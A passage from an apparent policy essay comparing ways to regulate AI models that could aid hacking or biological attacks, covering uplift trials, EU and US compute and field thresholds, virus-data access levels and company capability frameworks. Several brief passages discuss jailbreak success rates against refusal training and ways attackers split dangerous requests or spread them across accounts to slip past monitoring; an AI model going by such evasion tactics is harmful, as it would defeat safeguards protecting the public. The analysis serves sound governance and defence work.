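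Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview had improved much at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to look for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview.

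This doubt about Mythos strengthens the nonproliferation argument. If cheaper general-purpose models could already find many of the flaws, the ability was more widespread than the attention to a single model suggested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the AI Security Institute's similar conclusion that the gains were not confined to one model family.

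Restricting specialised hacking tools would be a poor substitute for restricting general-purpose models. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have outperformed people at detecting flaws for years, have been free to download, and became core tools for defenders. A government that restricted fuzzers but not general-purpose models would hinder defenders and do little about the new danger. For hacking, then, the nonproliferation argument is right to conclude that narrow controls miss the main threat. Resilience advocates can agree with that and still think that restricting general-purpose models would do more harm than good.

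### Biology

Researchers measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. Early studies found little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a RAND Corporation trial with 45 participants and an OpenAI trial with 100. Access to a language model did not significantly improve people's plans or knowledge in either trial. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on both. Peppin and colleagues, who included Kapoor, recommended concentrating on models made for biology rather than on all general-purpose models, the opposite of what the nonproliferation argument implies. They did not think the biological models of the time posed an immediate risk either.

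Later models did better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, but gives no significance test for these figures. It also lists an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift.

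#### Tasks on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and the researchers assigned each of them to one condition.

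With language models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models alone often beat the assisted novices, who evidently did not know how to make full use of them.

Participants knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. Also, answering an exam question about virology is very different from making a weapon.

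#### Tasks at the bench

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether this would let a novice do anything new in a laboratory, one researcher explains in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026). The biggest laboratory trial, which that researcher worked on, gave a much weaker result.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 people with little laboratory experience into an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The models'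 safety classifiers were off, so classifier refusals cannot explain a weak result.

Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). The language-model group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

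The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that, by a rough calculation, a study of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate more than half the time. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

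The participants' experience suggests why the gain was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone use a pipette may teach a beginner more than even an expert written answer.

These were also mid-2025 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites newer work in which leading models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Repeating the eight-week trial with current models would be far more informative than another exam, because a beginner may not be able to follow even accurate guidance successfully.

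The same review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, the second premise is partly wrong and the trials may have studied the wrong group. Hong and colleagues found no effect of earlier biology experience in the cell-growing task, but 84 per cent of their participants were near the bottom of the experience scale, so there was too little variation to test this well. The nonproliferation argument can still hold, because there are far more biology graduates than expert virologists and a general-purpose model is available to all of them.

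### Wider access and worse harm

A targeted control on biological models makes most sense if those models do something general-purpose ones do not. In the best-known account of the difference, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argues that language models widen access to existing knowledge, while biological design tools may make the worst possible harm more severe. These tools are specialised models for designing proteins or other biological agents, and a skilled group might use one to make a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature.

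Sandbrink cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995 and also tried to make biological weapons. Its lead biologist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant written protocols, but apparently lacked the practical knowledge to make one work. A good AI laboratory assistant might have helped him with that, but a design tool would have been little use until he had solved such basic problems.

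Sandbrink then considers what happens when people have both language models and design tools. Language models alone make many people somewhat more capable but hardly change what the most capable can do, while design tools alone raise that upper limit for a small number of experts. Together they could put the higher limit within reach of many people, because a language model could run the design tool and explain how to turn its output into something physical. Sandbrink warns that the distinction between them "might blur" as developers combine the two.

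It has blurred in some ways. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes a general-purpose system that would take a request in plain English, choose and program the right biological tool, translate the results, and write a laboratory protocol or even control automated equipment. Halstead did not think such systems were mature enough to empower a novice. AI agents have improved a great deal since, so the need to write code is probably much less of a barrier to using a design tool than it was in 2023. That supports the third premise.

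The difference in what the models can do has lasted better. In the laboratory trial, language models made mistakes on a kind of DNA sequence problem that specialised software handles routinely. Bloomfield and colleagues needed virus data to improve Evo 2's predictions of which coronavirus variants escape immunity, and no trial described here shows a general-purpose model making such predictions unaided. Sandbrink's distinction is therefore still useful for separating two abilities, but it no longer divides AI products neatly into two groups with different users.

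The argument is also awkward for people who want to restrict only specialised tools, because Sandbrink thought access controls suited language models better. Only a few companies could train the best language models, and the people those models might newly enable were mostly less skilled and unlikely to get round a control. Experts who could misuse a design tool often have a legitimate reason to use it, or the skill to get round a restriction. Halstead adds that many research groups in different countries develop design tools cheaply and usually publish them. Sandbrink still wanted developers to explore restricting access to some of the riskier specialised tools, partly because language models would make them easier to use.

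### How much a narrow control would remove

The argument depends heavily on whether a general-purpose model operates a specialised tool or replaces it. If the model only operates the tool, an attacker still needs the tool, so restricting it stops the attack. The third premise then makes a narrow control more useful. The control fails only where attackers do not need the tool or a general-purpose model can replace it.

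Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 per cent of the risk comes from attacks that need only specialised tools, 50 per cent from attacks that need only general-purpose models, and 20 per cent from attacks that need both. Attacks that need specialised tools then account for 50 per cent of the risk (30 + 20). A control that blocks 80 per cent of access to those tools removes 40 per cent of the total risk (0.8 × 50). If general-purpose models can replace the blocked tools half the time, the control removes only 20 per cent.

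The next table repeats the calculation for two other sets of shares and adds a control that instead blocks 80 per cent of access to general-purpose models.

| Share of risk needing tools only / general-purpose models only / both | Removed by the tool control | Removed if models replace the tool half the time | Removed by the general-purpose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 40% | 20% | 56% |
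| 5 / 90 / 5 | 8% | 4% | 76% |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 56% | 28% | 72% |

The second row resembles hacking, where hardly anything depends on a specialised tool that a government could usefully restrict. In the third row, general-purpose models are dangerous mainly because they give more people access to biological tools. Even there, controlling the models removes more of the risk than controlling the tools. But controlling the tools also removes much of it, and doesn't interfere with everyday uses of general-purpose models, such as email and homework.

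These figures give every attack equal weight. If attacks that involve a design tool would do ten times as much harm as the others, as Sandbrink's worry about worse pathogens might suggest, they would account for 500 of every 550 units of expected harm in the first row, or about 91 per cent. The narrow control would then remove about 73 per cent of the expected harm without replacement and 36 per cent with it. Whether the control misses the main threat could therefore depend on whether the threat is measured by the number of attacks or by deaths.

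Nobody knows the real shares. Trials so far have measured whether language models help people, but they provide little evidence on how often a general-purpose model could replace a restricted tool, which the argument's conclusion partly depends on. Researchers could estimate this by giving general-purpose models and a restricted biological model the same prediction tasks and comparing their scores, provided that the test did not produce dangerous designs.

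### Whether partial cover is worth its cost

The simplest reply to the nonproliferation argument is that a control can be worth having even if it leaves most of the risk. Suppose the broad control in the first example costs society ten times as much as the narrow one. The narrow control then removes 20 points of risk per unit of cost, even after allowing for replacement, while the broad one removes 5.6.

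A government can also adopt both. If the two controls worked independently and no replacement occurred, together they would remove about 83 per cent of the risk, 27 percentage points more than the broad control alone. An advocate of nonproliferation whose only worry is coverage should therefore support the narrow control and keep asking for the broad one.

But these calculations are generous in assuming that controls would block 80 per cent of access, because controls cannot usefully block a tool that researchers have already published. If Sandbrink is right that skilled attackers are the hardest to keep away from design tools, the people with the remaining 20 per cent of access would include those most able to misuse it.

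The benefit may also shrink. If general-purpose models replace the restricted tool nine times in ten, the narrow control in the first example removes only 4 per cent of the risk. The restriction would still take up biologists' time but provide very little protection. The reply holds only while replacement stays fairly rare, so a control justified by it requires regular tests of what general-purpose models can do.

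### Safeguards on closed models

A second reply is that general-purpose models do not need broad controls if their developers can block dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They call such safeguards "fairly robust" and describe some AI systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one got through. They also want companies to verify users, so that a virologist can get help that an anonymous account cannot, and the company can cut off anyone who repeatedly tries to misuse the model.

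OpenAI reports progress in blocking hacking requests. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 83 per cent of the time. But real attempts are not independent. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, and a company may close an account long before the twentieth attempt. An attack usually takes many steps, so one success is rarely enough.

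An older result from biology is less encouraging. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Most of those models dated from the first half of 2025, and developers have since added stronger classifiers to some of them. The figure is also self-reported, so it doesn't measure how much truly dangerous information participants got.

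Safeguards of this kind are a targeted control on a general-purpose model, which undermines the claim that the only choice is between restricting small biological models and restricting chatbots altogether. But they work only while someone other than the attacker runs the model, so as closed models become better protected, open-weight models make up more of the remaining threat.

### The lag between closed and open-weight models

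Kapoor and Narayanan mainly reply that restricting advanced models gains little time, because publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the best. They would rather spend the effort on testing the defences of schools and hospitals and on paying people to report software flaws.

They assert the lag without measuring it. Sandbrink also wrote, in 2023, that open alternatives were often only a few months behind. Hacking provides a better-dated example. An American developer's test suggested that Zhipu's open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months. If Epoch AI is right that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, an open-weight model reached its level about two months before the best models would have on the old trend. This comparison is rough because the developer's test and Epoch's index measure different things. The lag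 for biology could also be longer or shorter.

Whether five months is "little" depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose attackers can get a new ability only from open-weight models, which gain it five months after closed ones, and defenders start work as soon as a closed model shows it. A software company that needs six months to fix its products would be exposed for one month instead of six, a reduction of 83 per cent. A water utility that needs five years to replace its control systems would be exposed for 55 months instead of 60, a reduction of only 8 per cent. The delay recurs with each new generation of models, so quick defenders would benefit every time, while slow ones would fall further behind.

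The lag therefore helps most with software that needs protection least. A few months help least in the cases Hendrycks and colleagues give as examples of slow defence, such as old infrastructure and cures for new viruses. They would answer that this is a reason to stop the release of dangerous open weights rather than just delay access to closed models. They also agree that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution", and value it for giving governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

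Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate assumes that governments will not restrict open-weight models, so it cannot show how much a restriction would lengthen the lag. A worldwide ban might lengthen it considerably. A ban by the United States alone would lengthen it much less, because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models and anyone can download them.

Once a capable open-weight model is out, it also changes how developers judge the next release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection tested whether an early version of its Beam model gave novices more help than the Chinese open model Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. The comparison makes sense for a single decision, because a model that adds nothing to what people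 can already download adds little risk. But if every developer uses the latest open model as its baseline, each release can give a little more help than the last, and the total increase can become large without any one release looking dangerous.

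## Boundaries based on how a model is built

Finding out how much a model would help an attacker is slow and expensive. The largest laboratory trial took eight weeks and still left the answer uncertain. A rule based on how a model was built avoids most of that work, because before anyone else uses the model, its developer knows its purpose, its training data and how much computing went into it. But people fear what the model can do, and how it was built is only an indirect indicator of that. Such a rule may cover harmless models, miss dangerous ones, or both.

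### The field a model is built for

A boundary based on field covers either all the models built for a subject or none of them. The EU's AI Act leaves out the models built for much of biology, apparently unintentionally.

The Act's rules for AI models apply only to general-purpose models, which it defines as those that show "significant generality" and competently perform many distinct tasks. Developers cannot measure generality directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

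The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Much heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", including testing them for serious dangers, reporting incidents and protecting them from theft. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission can add others to this group. A model that isn't general-purpose is exempt from these safety duties, however dangerous it is.

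The language requirement excludes biological models. The Commission chose it because models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the rules include one trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations just to play chess and another trained just to model weather or physical systems. A model that processes and generates proteins seems closer to these examples than to a chatbot.

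*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. ESM3 can do many jobs within biology, and even its smallest version has more than the one billion parameters that the EU AI Act's preamble associates with generality. But it doesn't use human language, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

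This is odd, because the Act's preamble names easier weapons development as a systemic risk, and its criteria for identifying such risks mention models that work with biological sequences. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that the guidance misses the models that could do most to make a biological attack worse. It is uncertain how much worse they could make one. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but they call this judgement subjective and did not test it.

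Hopkins suggests two ways to close the gap. The Commission's AI Office could interpret "language" to include protein and DNA sequences, or it could use an exception in the guidelines for models that fail the rough test but are unusually general. Qureshi and colleagues add that the EU could amend the Act so that a model can pose a systemic risk without being general-purpose. Amending the Act would take much longer, but it is the only one of these changes that deals with the underlying mistake of making generality a condition for regulating a danger that doesn't depend on it.

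Classifying ESM3 as general-purpose would achieve little by itself. Its training took less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so EvolutionaryScale would mostly have to provide documentation. To require safety testing, the Commission would also have to decide that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That comparison is awkward because ESM3 cannot write text. The gap still seems to exist, since at the end of July 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) described a test with the same compute threshold and a similar requirement about output.

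A model's field is a poor guide to its danger, though officials can usually check it easily because developers advertise what their models are for. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models. But *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a Science article by some of the researchers who later proposed the virus-data controls, argued that only a narrow set of advanced biological models needed oversight. A rule for "biological models" would mostly burden people whose work nobody is worried about.

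A field boundary is also easy to widen. Under Hopkins' first proposal, officials could bring a whole class of models under the Act by reinterpreting one word, without any parliamentary vote. That extension would be justified if protein models add to the danger the Act was written to address. But an interpretation of "language" broad enough to cover proteins might also cover chemical formulas or musical notation. Advocates of openness usually expect controls to spread from specialised models to general-purpose ones, but this proposal would extend them from general-purpose models to specialised ones.

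### When a language model learns more biology

If a developer trained a chatbot further on virology papers and viral genomes, it would probably still be general-purpose under EU rules. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that preceded the guidelines, states that a model can remain general even after someone tunes it to be particularly good at tasks in one domain. If the original developer does the extra training, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage, and the developer's duties continue.

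A person who modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the extra training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

Few people who add biology to a chatbot would come close to the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide training data, takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the formula explained below. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Training the model on another 10 billion tokens of virology would take about 4.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, one five-hundredth of the threshold. The European Commission set the threshold high so that most people who fine-tune models would not have to comply.

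The threshold of a third of the original compute may be a sensible sign that a model has changed overall, but it is poor at detecting a single new hazardous ability, because a modest amount of the right data can improve a model in one subject and leave its other abilities much the same. The threshold is only a guide, so the Commission could still hold a modifier who stayed below it responsible, but someone would have to notice the change first.

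A rule written for biological models would handle this chatbot no better. Nearly all its training data was ordinary text, so the developer could reasonably say that it was not a biological model. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that scientists are making rapid progress in combining biological models with general-purpose models and AI agents, so it is hard to judge what the combination can do from the field of any one model.

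### The data a model learns from

A boundary based on data applies to a dataset, whether the person who wants it is building a protein model or a chatbot. The most detailed example is the proposal Bloomfield and colleagues published in February 2026, which defines five Biosecurity Data Levels for virus data. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on hazardous biological data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

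| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not listed below | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with download logs, limits on bulk downloads and a record of the user's purpose |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Identity checks, physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
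| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | What makes variants from families with pandemic potential spread faster, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

A model learns from genomes what a working virus looks like. It can learn from laboratory measurements which mutations help the virus escape antibodies, which is much closer to what an attacker would want to know. The controls therefore become stricter as the data become more directly useful to an attacker.

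Most data stays open because it gives little help of this kind, and because scientists need shared data to check and build on one another's work. All the restricted levels concern viruses, so data on the bacterium that causes anthrax would stay at level 0. The restrictions would apply only to data that researchers create in future, which makes them less burdensome but leaves anything already in a public archive available.

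The upper levels closely match the purpose of the control. Level 1 is harder to justify because it covers sequences of viruses that infect any eukaryote, including those that infect only wheat. Bloomfield and colleagues include such data because a model could learn general patterns of viral genomes from it. The controls at this level are light, but they would apply to many researchers whose work has nothing to do with pandemics.

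#### Who would decide

Deciding which level a dataset belongs to is harder than logging who downloads it. Existing US rules ask scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which Bloomfield and colleagues criticise as too vague. But they use the same phrase to define their own levels, which depend on the abilities that data are reasonably anticipated to give an AI system.

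They describe these definitions as preliminary and want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn them into objective rules. The board would name the virus families, kinds of measurement and quantities of data that belong to each level. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal its decision to a neutral body. Unlike many earlier US rules on hazardous research, these would apply to companies as well as to researchers with government grants.

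Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadlines and appeals because of problems with an earlier system at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. Scientists have also complained that some refusals seemed arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research. A board for virus data could become just as obstructive even if it never added a dataset to its list.

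The board could also widen the control within virology, by adding virus families or moving data up a level. It would have no general authority over chatbots. But the weights of any model trained in the secure environment on the most hazardous data would normally stay there, because they contain what the model learned. A chatbot whose developer never used the restricted data would be unaffected.

Much of this protection depends on Congress passing the law. If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues would have the NIH or similar agencies write the first rules. Those agencies could change the rules without a vote in Congress, as American officials did with the rules on encryption and AI chips.

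#### Leaving viral data out

Some developers already apply a data boundary voluntarily. The Arc Institute did so with Evo 2, and EvolutionaryScale excluded viral proteins from ESM3's training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that this exclusion noticeably reduced ESM3's performance on virus benchmarks, but they do not say by how much. That reduction and Evo 2's poor results on human viruses both support their assumption that abilities depend on particular data.

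People with the weights and suitable data can partly undo an exclusion, as the later fine-tuning of Evo 2 showed. Excluding data is therefore a weak protection for an open-weight model when the missing data is public. Levels 3 and 4 would instead withhold new measurements that an attacker could not simply download.

This protection depends on models continuing to need such measurements, and some already predict viral fitness without them. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological AI tools to keep learning patterns from large datasets. Bloomfield and colleagues note that producing biological data takes money and expertise, whereas computing is becoming easier to obtain. But a data boundary can also fail suddenly if one laboratory in a country without the rule publishes a dataset openly. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will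 work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

### Training compute

A compute boundary covers every model whose training took more than a set number of operations. For many language models, developers can estimate that number from just two facts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the approximation

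C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training.

For Evo 2, a token is a single letter of DNA. The Arc Institute trained the larger version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Evo 2's design differs slightly from the one the formula assumes, but the comparison that follows would change only if the estimate were about 22 times too high.

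#### The two thresholds in the 2023 US order

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set separate reporting thresholds for biological models and other models. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, developers who used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train a model primarily on biological sequences had to report to the federal government on their cybersecurity, their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find dangerous behaviour) and other ways they managed risk. For other models the threshold was a thousand times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers did not need permission to exceed either threshold.

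The lower threshold for biology made sense, because specialised models are smaller. But it worked only for models that were clearly biological, such as Evo 2, which would have been at about 22 times the threshold. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 5 per cent of them on biology, would have used 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on biology, more than Evo 2's entire training. Its developer would have had nothing to report, because the model was not primarily biological and its total was half the general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

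The comparison is rough, because a model trained on papers about viruses does not learn the same things as one trained on DNA. But the order would have covered a model whose developers had deliberately left human viruses out of its training data, and not one that might have learned about them and could also explain laboratory procedures.

The thresholds missed small models too. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting protein shapes, took at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about 1/270 of the lower threshold. The program's developers used eight chips for four weeks, which would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. The paper concludes that limits on computing are impractical for most biological design tools.

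The smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, probably falls below the threshold as well. Qureshi and colleagues put its training at 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they also report imply about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The higher figure seems to be for the largest version, which Hopkins puts at 10<sup>24</sup>. If so, counting proteins as a language would bring the largest ESM3 within the EU's rough test but not the smallest, which is the easiest to misuse.

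| Model | Training compute | 2023 US order | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | No report | Outside |
| Smallest ESM3 | About 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No report | Outside |
| Evo 2 | About 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Report | Probably outside, as it generates no human language |
| Imagined general-purpose model | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No report | Covered, with systemic risk presumed |

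The American and European rules give opposite answers for both of the larger models, and neither covers the two small ones.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as part of what the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* calls a largely hands-off approach to regulation. Evo 2 came out the following month, so its developers never had to report. But a later order renewed the revoked order's provision on screening purchases of synthetic DNA in federally funded research, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

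#### Easy to check and easy to change

Compute is the easiest of these boundaries to check. A developer can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. A company that rents out the chips could confirm much of this without seeing the training data. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure. Checking whether a model learned "primarily" from biological sequences is harder, because someone has to examine the data.

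Officials can easily change the number. In its 2025 draft, the Commission proposed 10<sup>22</sup> operations as the level at which a model would probably count as general-purpose. It later raised the level to 10<sup>23</sup>, having decided that some of the models behind the lower figure were unrepresentative because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. The law firm Freshfields notes that fewer models would qualify as a result. Officials could lower the number just as easily after an incident.

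A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers train larger ones, even if nobody decides to widen it. This has mattered less in biology. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* reports that biology models grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and that development then slowed.

Better methods let developers get the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed to match Evo 2 halved every year, it would fall below 10<sup>23</sup> operations in about four and a half years. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, could bring it below that level sooner. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers do not have to count the compute that went into the larger model, so a small model could acquire a dangerous ability from it and still fall below the threshold.

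*AI and biosecurity* proposed covering biological models trained with very large amounts of computing, such as more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that was not widely available. Evo 2 was trained with about 45 times less computing than the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, so nearly all the models covered would have qualified because of their data.

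### Which boundary lasts longest

A boundary based on training data is the hardest to widen. To go from restricting virus measurements to restricting chatbots in general, officials would need a new rule about a different kind of thing. A field boundary can widen when someone reinterprets a word, and a compute boundary when someone changes a number. The advantage of a data boundary depends on the law naming virus families and kinds of measurement, because a law about "dangerous training data" would be much easier to broaden.

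Of these boundaries, a compute threshold stops covering hazardous models soonest, at least in biology. Useful design tools were already far below the American threshold when Biden signed the order, and each improvement in efficiency lets more models fall below it. A rule based on a model's field would cover biological tools trained with little compute, but it would miss a chatbot that had learned the same skills. It is harder to predict how long a boundary based on training data would last, because it could work for years and then fail when someone publishes a hazardous dataset.

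Compute is more useful for general-purpose models, since the most capable ones still tend to need very large training runs. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and lets developers argue that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Regulators can use a threshold this way to select models for closer examination without relying on it to determine which are dangerous.

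None of these boundaries works well for hacking, where the danger comes from general-purpose models. A compute threshold could have covered the models that caused alarm in 2026, but it would also have covered others that posed no unusual threat. Hacking also has no close equivalent of the virus measurements, because models learn to find software flaws and to write and repair programs from much the same code. A government that withheld that code would also withhold what defenders need.

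## Boundaries based on capability, access or conduct

A chatbot and a protein model may give an attacker the same help even though their developers built them in different ways. Some controls avoid this problem by depending on what a model can do, who may use it, or what a person does with it, rather than on how it was built.

### What a model can do

A capability boundary covers every model that can do a named dangerous task to a stated standard. The most developed examples are in AI companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

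OpenAI combines test results with expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then recommends safeguards. On this basis, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, because tests rarely prove that an ability is absent. If a model failed all 12 runs of a hacking test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A company that waited for proof of danger would release some models that this standard would hold back.

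Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer can choose from several safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists the main ones for biology: removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, and limiting who has access. All of these have gaps. A model may infer the missing knowledge from harmless material, and an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

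A capability boundary treats specialised and general-purpose models the same because only the task matters. The EU's safety rules leave out ESM3 because it doesn't use human language, but a rule about helping people make pathogens would apply to both ESM3 and ChatGPT. Safeguards are harder to apply equally. The Frontier Model Forum notes that refusal training and monitoring are common for language models but still theoretical for biological tools, partly because it is unclear what counts as a dangerous output. A string of amino acids reveals much less about a user's purpose than a question in English. If a protein model crossed the boundary, its developer would mostly have to rely on filtering data and restricting access.

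#### Coverage that grows without a new rule

As models improve, more of them cross a fixed threshold. The first may be a company's most expensive model, but cheaper models follow, and eventually open-weight models that run on a laptop do too.

A control based on a dangerous ability covers more models as more of them gain that ability, but its intended scope stays the same because it was always meant for any model with the ability. A compute threshold also covers more models each year, but many of those have no dangerous ability.

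An advocate of openness could reply that the label makes little difference. A rule that affected three companies when a legislature passed it might affect most of the software industry five years later, without another vote. When officials propose to extend a control, the people it would affect have a chance to organise, as 235 companies did over open-weight models in July 2026. If the control's reach grows automatically, they would have to oppose it at the start, when it affects almost none of them.

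A fixed threshold can also stay in place after the danger has shrunk. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking refers to well-defended systems, so models need more skill to reach it as defences improve. A threshold for helping novices make known pathogens doesn't adjust in this way. If better vaccines and stricter checks on DNA orders made those pathogens much less dangerous, a model could still be above the threshold, and the control would restrict more than the remaining danger justified.

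#### How many novices?

Capability boundaries are hard to check. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter AI Lab Watch objects that the High threshold for biology does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices (100 in a million) to create a threat or all of them. The threshold also needs a baseline, because some novices in the eight-week laboratory trial succeeded without language models. It should depend on how many more succeed with a model's help.

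AI Lab Watch also finds the High threshold for hacking vague. A model reaches the threshold only if it can automate the work, but it might make human attackers far more effective before then.

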